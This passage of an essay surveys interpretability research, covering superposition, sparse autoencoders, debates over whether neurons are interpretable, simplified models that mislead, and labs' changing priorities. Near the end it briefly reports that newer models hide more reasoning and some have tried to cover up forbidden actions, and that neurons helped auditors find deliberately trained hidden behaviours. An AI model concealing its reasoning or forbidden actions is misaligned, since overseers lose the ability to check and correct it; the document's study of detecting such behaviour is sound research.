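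The scheme fails when two concepts that aren't neighbours occur together. Each then scores 0.19 and disappears, while the absent concept between them scores 0.62 and shows up. If each of the five concepts is independently present 1 per cent of the time, two or more occur together only about once in 1,000 occasions. If each is present half the time, this happens on 81 per cent of occasions. Superposition therefore works well for rare concepts but badly for common ones. A network with thousands of neurons instead of two has room for a huge number of arrows that are nearly at right angles, so the errors are smaller.

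If large networks work this way, researchers can't understand them neuron by neuron and have to recover the arrows first. They built sparse autoencoders to do this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activity of one layer using many more units, and is trained to rebuild the original activity from them. Training also penalises having many units active at once, in the hope that each unit will come to stand for one concept. An ideal autoencoder for the two neurons above would have five units, which is unusual for a simplified model because it has more parts than the thing it represents.

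Autoencoders rebuild a network's internal activity imperfectly. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model made it predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The damage looked small in published scores because of the scale used to report the loss. Nanda replied that the point seemed true, though it is hard to convert the loss into computation accurately, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

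Researchers also disagree about whether networks represent concepts as directions at all. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) reports training a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activity at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated one. Hewitt accepts that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure. But these vectors were trained to violate that structure, so they are better evidence of what a network can do with unusual input than of how it normally represents concepts.

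### Were the neurons tangled in the first place?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for those mixed neurons. He had helped find the original evidence in 2019, when he and Chris Olah saw a car feature in Inception v1 spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this for a way of storing the car feature until later neurons could read it out. On a second look, no later neuron uses that combination. According to a Newsroom America report on the essay (2026), the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both.

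Researchers had been able to interpret almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, and 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader concepts, not mixtures of unrelated ones. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars where a large one had several for particular kinds of car. If this holds generally, a small network would be something like a blurred version of a large one, which would help anyone who uses scaled-down networks to understand larger ones.

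Cammarata has another explanation for many of the mixtures that remain, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call its jobs unrelated. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in a language model with 32 billion parameters have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. He calls the audits behind this estimate preliminary, and warns that the figure depends on how weak a response one counts and what one regards as a single job.

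Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's own neurons could describe its computations as compactly as the features of sparse autoencoders. The month after Cammarata's essay, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

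Facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented things related to that fact. So a fact may be widely distributed and still be interpretable, which weakens one common reason for not trying to explain networks through individual neurons.

### What survives of the toy model

Vectors can overlap in the way the toy model of superposition requires, and Elhage's small networks learned to use this overlap. But the inference that mixed neurons in larger networks have the same cause is weak. A neuron can also look mixed because of a faulty design, a shared shape that nobody noticed or a category that grew over time, and the toy model included none of these.

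Superposition may also occur in a transformer's residual stream rather than in its neurons. The residual stream is a shared list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, and it has to carry everything that later layers need. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the pressure to compress is much greater there than in the neurons, and that superposition in both places would create too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still assume that neurons are mixed, but they study another consequence of compression. When many concepts pass through the same narrow channel, some end up with strong connections that are useless or harmful to the model. Someone reading the weights as a program would mistake these connections for part of the design.

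The toy model has therefore been more useful for raising questions than for explaining large networks. Inception v1 also misled researchers, but not because of its size, since the improved version is just as large. A researcher who wants to learn about large networks from a small one has to ask whether it shares their design, which is a separate question from whether it is big enough.

### Readable parts and a very long whole

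Even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, a list of what each neuron does is not yet a short explanation of the network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to his essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to show that few neurons matter at any one moment. They used a language model with 35 billion parameters, made up of many "experts", only some of which work on each piece of text. When they silenced the least active 92.2 per cent of expert neurons, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

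inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in loss each time. In Google's Gemma 3 series, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest version to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token, which is a word or a piece of one, rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, expert-free models, though in one of them only by a factor of 1.4.

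If each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect ten-word description, explaining one token would take nearly three million words. Most of the neurons may not matter to a researcher's particular question, and tracing only those that do could make the explanation much shorter. But the length of the full description is close to what Lillicrap and Kording predicted, since a network that contains a lot of knowledge about the world would have a long description even if every line were clear.

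The descriptions are fairly good. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write one for each neuron they studied, and another model could use it to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a random one than from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. For strong activity, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that a simulation could have undone.

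### Stand-ins that fail on unfamiliar input

The second approach, simplifying a network and studying the result, has a more serious difficulty. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated it using small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets of 20 types. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open, so the next closing bracket after "( [ ] {" has to be "}". The networks learned to work out how deeply nested each position was and to use that to find the bracket they had to match.

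The network compares lists of numbers to choose which earlier bracket to attend to. Friedman and colleagues reduced these lists to the four combinations that varied most, a standard way to make a network's activity easier to inspect. On strings with familiar structures, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On strings with new structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often made different predictions, so anyone relying on it would have wrongly expected the original to fail.

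A different simplification erred in the opposite direction and would have made the network look more capable than it was. The original spreads its attention over several earlier brackets, and the researchers forced it to attend only to the one it weighted most heavily. This simplified version matched the original on new structures, but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training, of which the original got about 75 per cent right. A simplified model that matches the original on one kind of new input may therefore not match it on another.

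The first simplification went wrong because it kept the combinations that vary most, which are not always the ones that matter most. In this network, one such combination mainly showed whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That separates depth 3 from depth 4 but not from depth 5, so it is often enough for simple strings but not for harder ones. A combination that captured a finer distinction that the training examples seldom required would vary little, so the method would discard it.

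Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java functions, then tested them on other programming languages as well. When they simplified one component that seemed to copy names from earlier in the code, the simplified network agreed with the original on 75 per cent of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61 per cent in another language. The gap was small for characters such as spaces, which depend mostly on their neighbours, and there was no gap for more deeply nested Java code. These networks were still small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would widen the gap.

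The constant that replaced part of the simulated fly's brain had the same weakness, since it worked for finding food but not for learning. A replacement can be trusted only in conditions like those where someone has compared it with the original, but people who worry about AI mostly want to know what a system will do in untested conditions.

### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published attribution graphs to explain how one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrives at a particular answer. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to stand in for the model's neurons, using features that people can label. For a given prompt, they traced which features acted on which others and drew the result as a graph. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a step for "Texas" between the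 question and "Austin".

On their own, the stand-ins gave the same next word as the original only about half the time. The researchers therefore added a correction for each prompt that made the two agree exactly, so a graph is reliable for the prompt it came from but may not hold for others. They checked some graphs by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the answer changed as expected. They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

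The same year, OpenAI's researchers trained networks to be simple from the start, rather than simplifying finished ones. They required nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks in computer code, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, the circuits involved were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. But these networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. They are good evidence that some tasks have short solutions a network can learn, but studying them alone can't show whether ordinary networks use the same solutions.

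### Disappointments and changes of plan

Dan Hendrycks and his co-author, who argued from the size of a network's weights, also listed past disappointments. Heat maps that were supposed to show which parts of an image a network relied on sometimes looked much the same for an untrained network. Neurons in the language model BERT seemed to have clear meanings, but researchers found different meanings when they tried other collections of text. A team at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test, and their explanation held up only partly when they changed the letters. The BERT and Chinchilla cases are failures of the kind Friedman described, in which an explanation fits the data it came from but not new data.

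The list also included sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave these lower priority, reporting that they did worse than a much simpler method at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. By the end of that year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) described the team's further turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it can measure success. Anthropic's team has made a similar move. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by taking them apart, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

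These decisions don't imply that networks can't be explained. Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and some have tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do, so investigators need to look inside them now. The team is also studying models at several levels of abstraction, which is roughly what Gao and Ganguli recommended for brains and Hendrycks for AI. Still, both teams had more access and money to reverse-engineer networks than almost anyone, and neither has produced a full account of a large one.

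Researchers have found uses for partial explanations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that single neurons, picked by what they respond to and what they add to the output, detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model. Such an auditor needs to find a few relevant parts, which doesn't require a theory of the rest.

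Opinions are still far apart at the end of 2026. Some readers called Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year. Newsroom America also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture, because researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because Cammarata is talking about how many neurons have a recognisable function, while Hilton is talking about how much of the whole computation anyone can explain.

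More labels for neurons won't settle that difference. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that this research was originally meant to anticipate novel and harmful behaviour, and argues that how readable a network looks depends on the text used to test it. A better test would use the descriptions to predict what a large model will do on prompts unlike any used to produce them, and compare those predictions with the predictions of someone who has seen only the model's inputs and outputs. For the network that adds modulo 113, predictions based on the descriptions would be far more accurate, but nobody has shown the same for a large language model as a whole.
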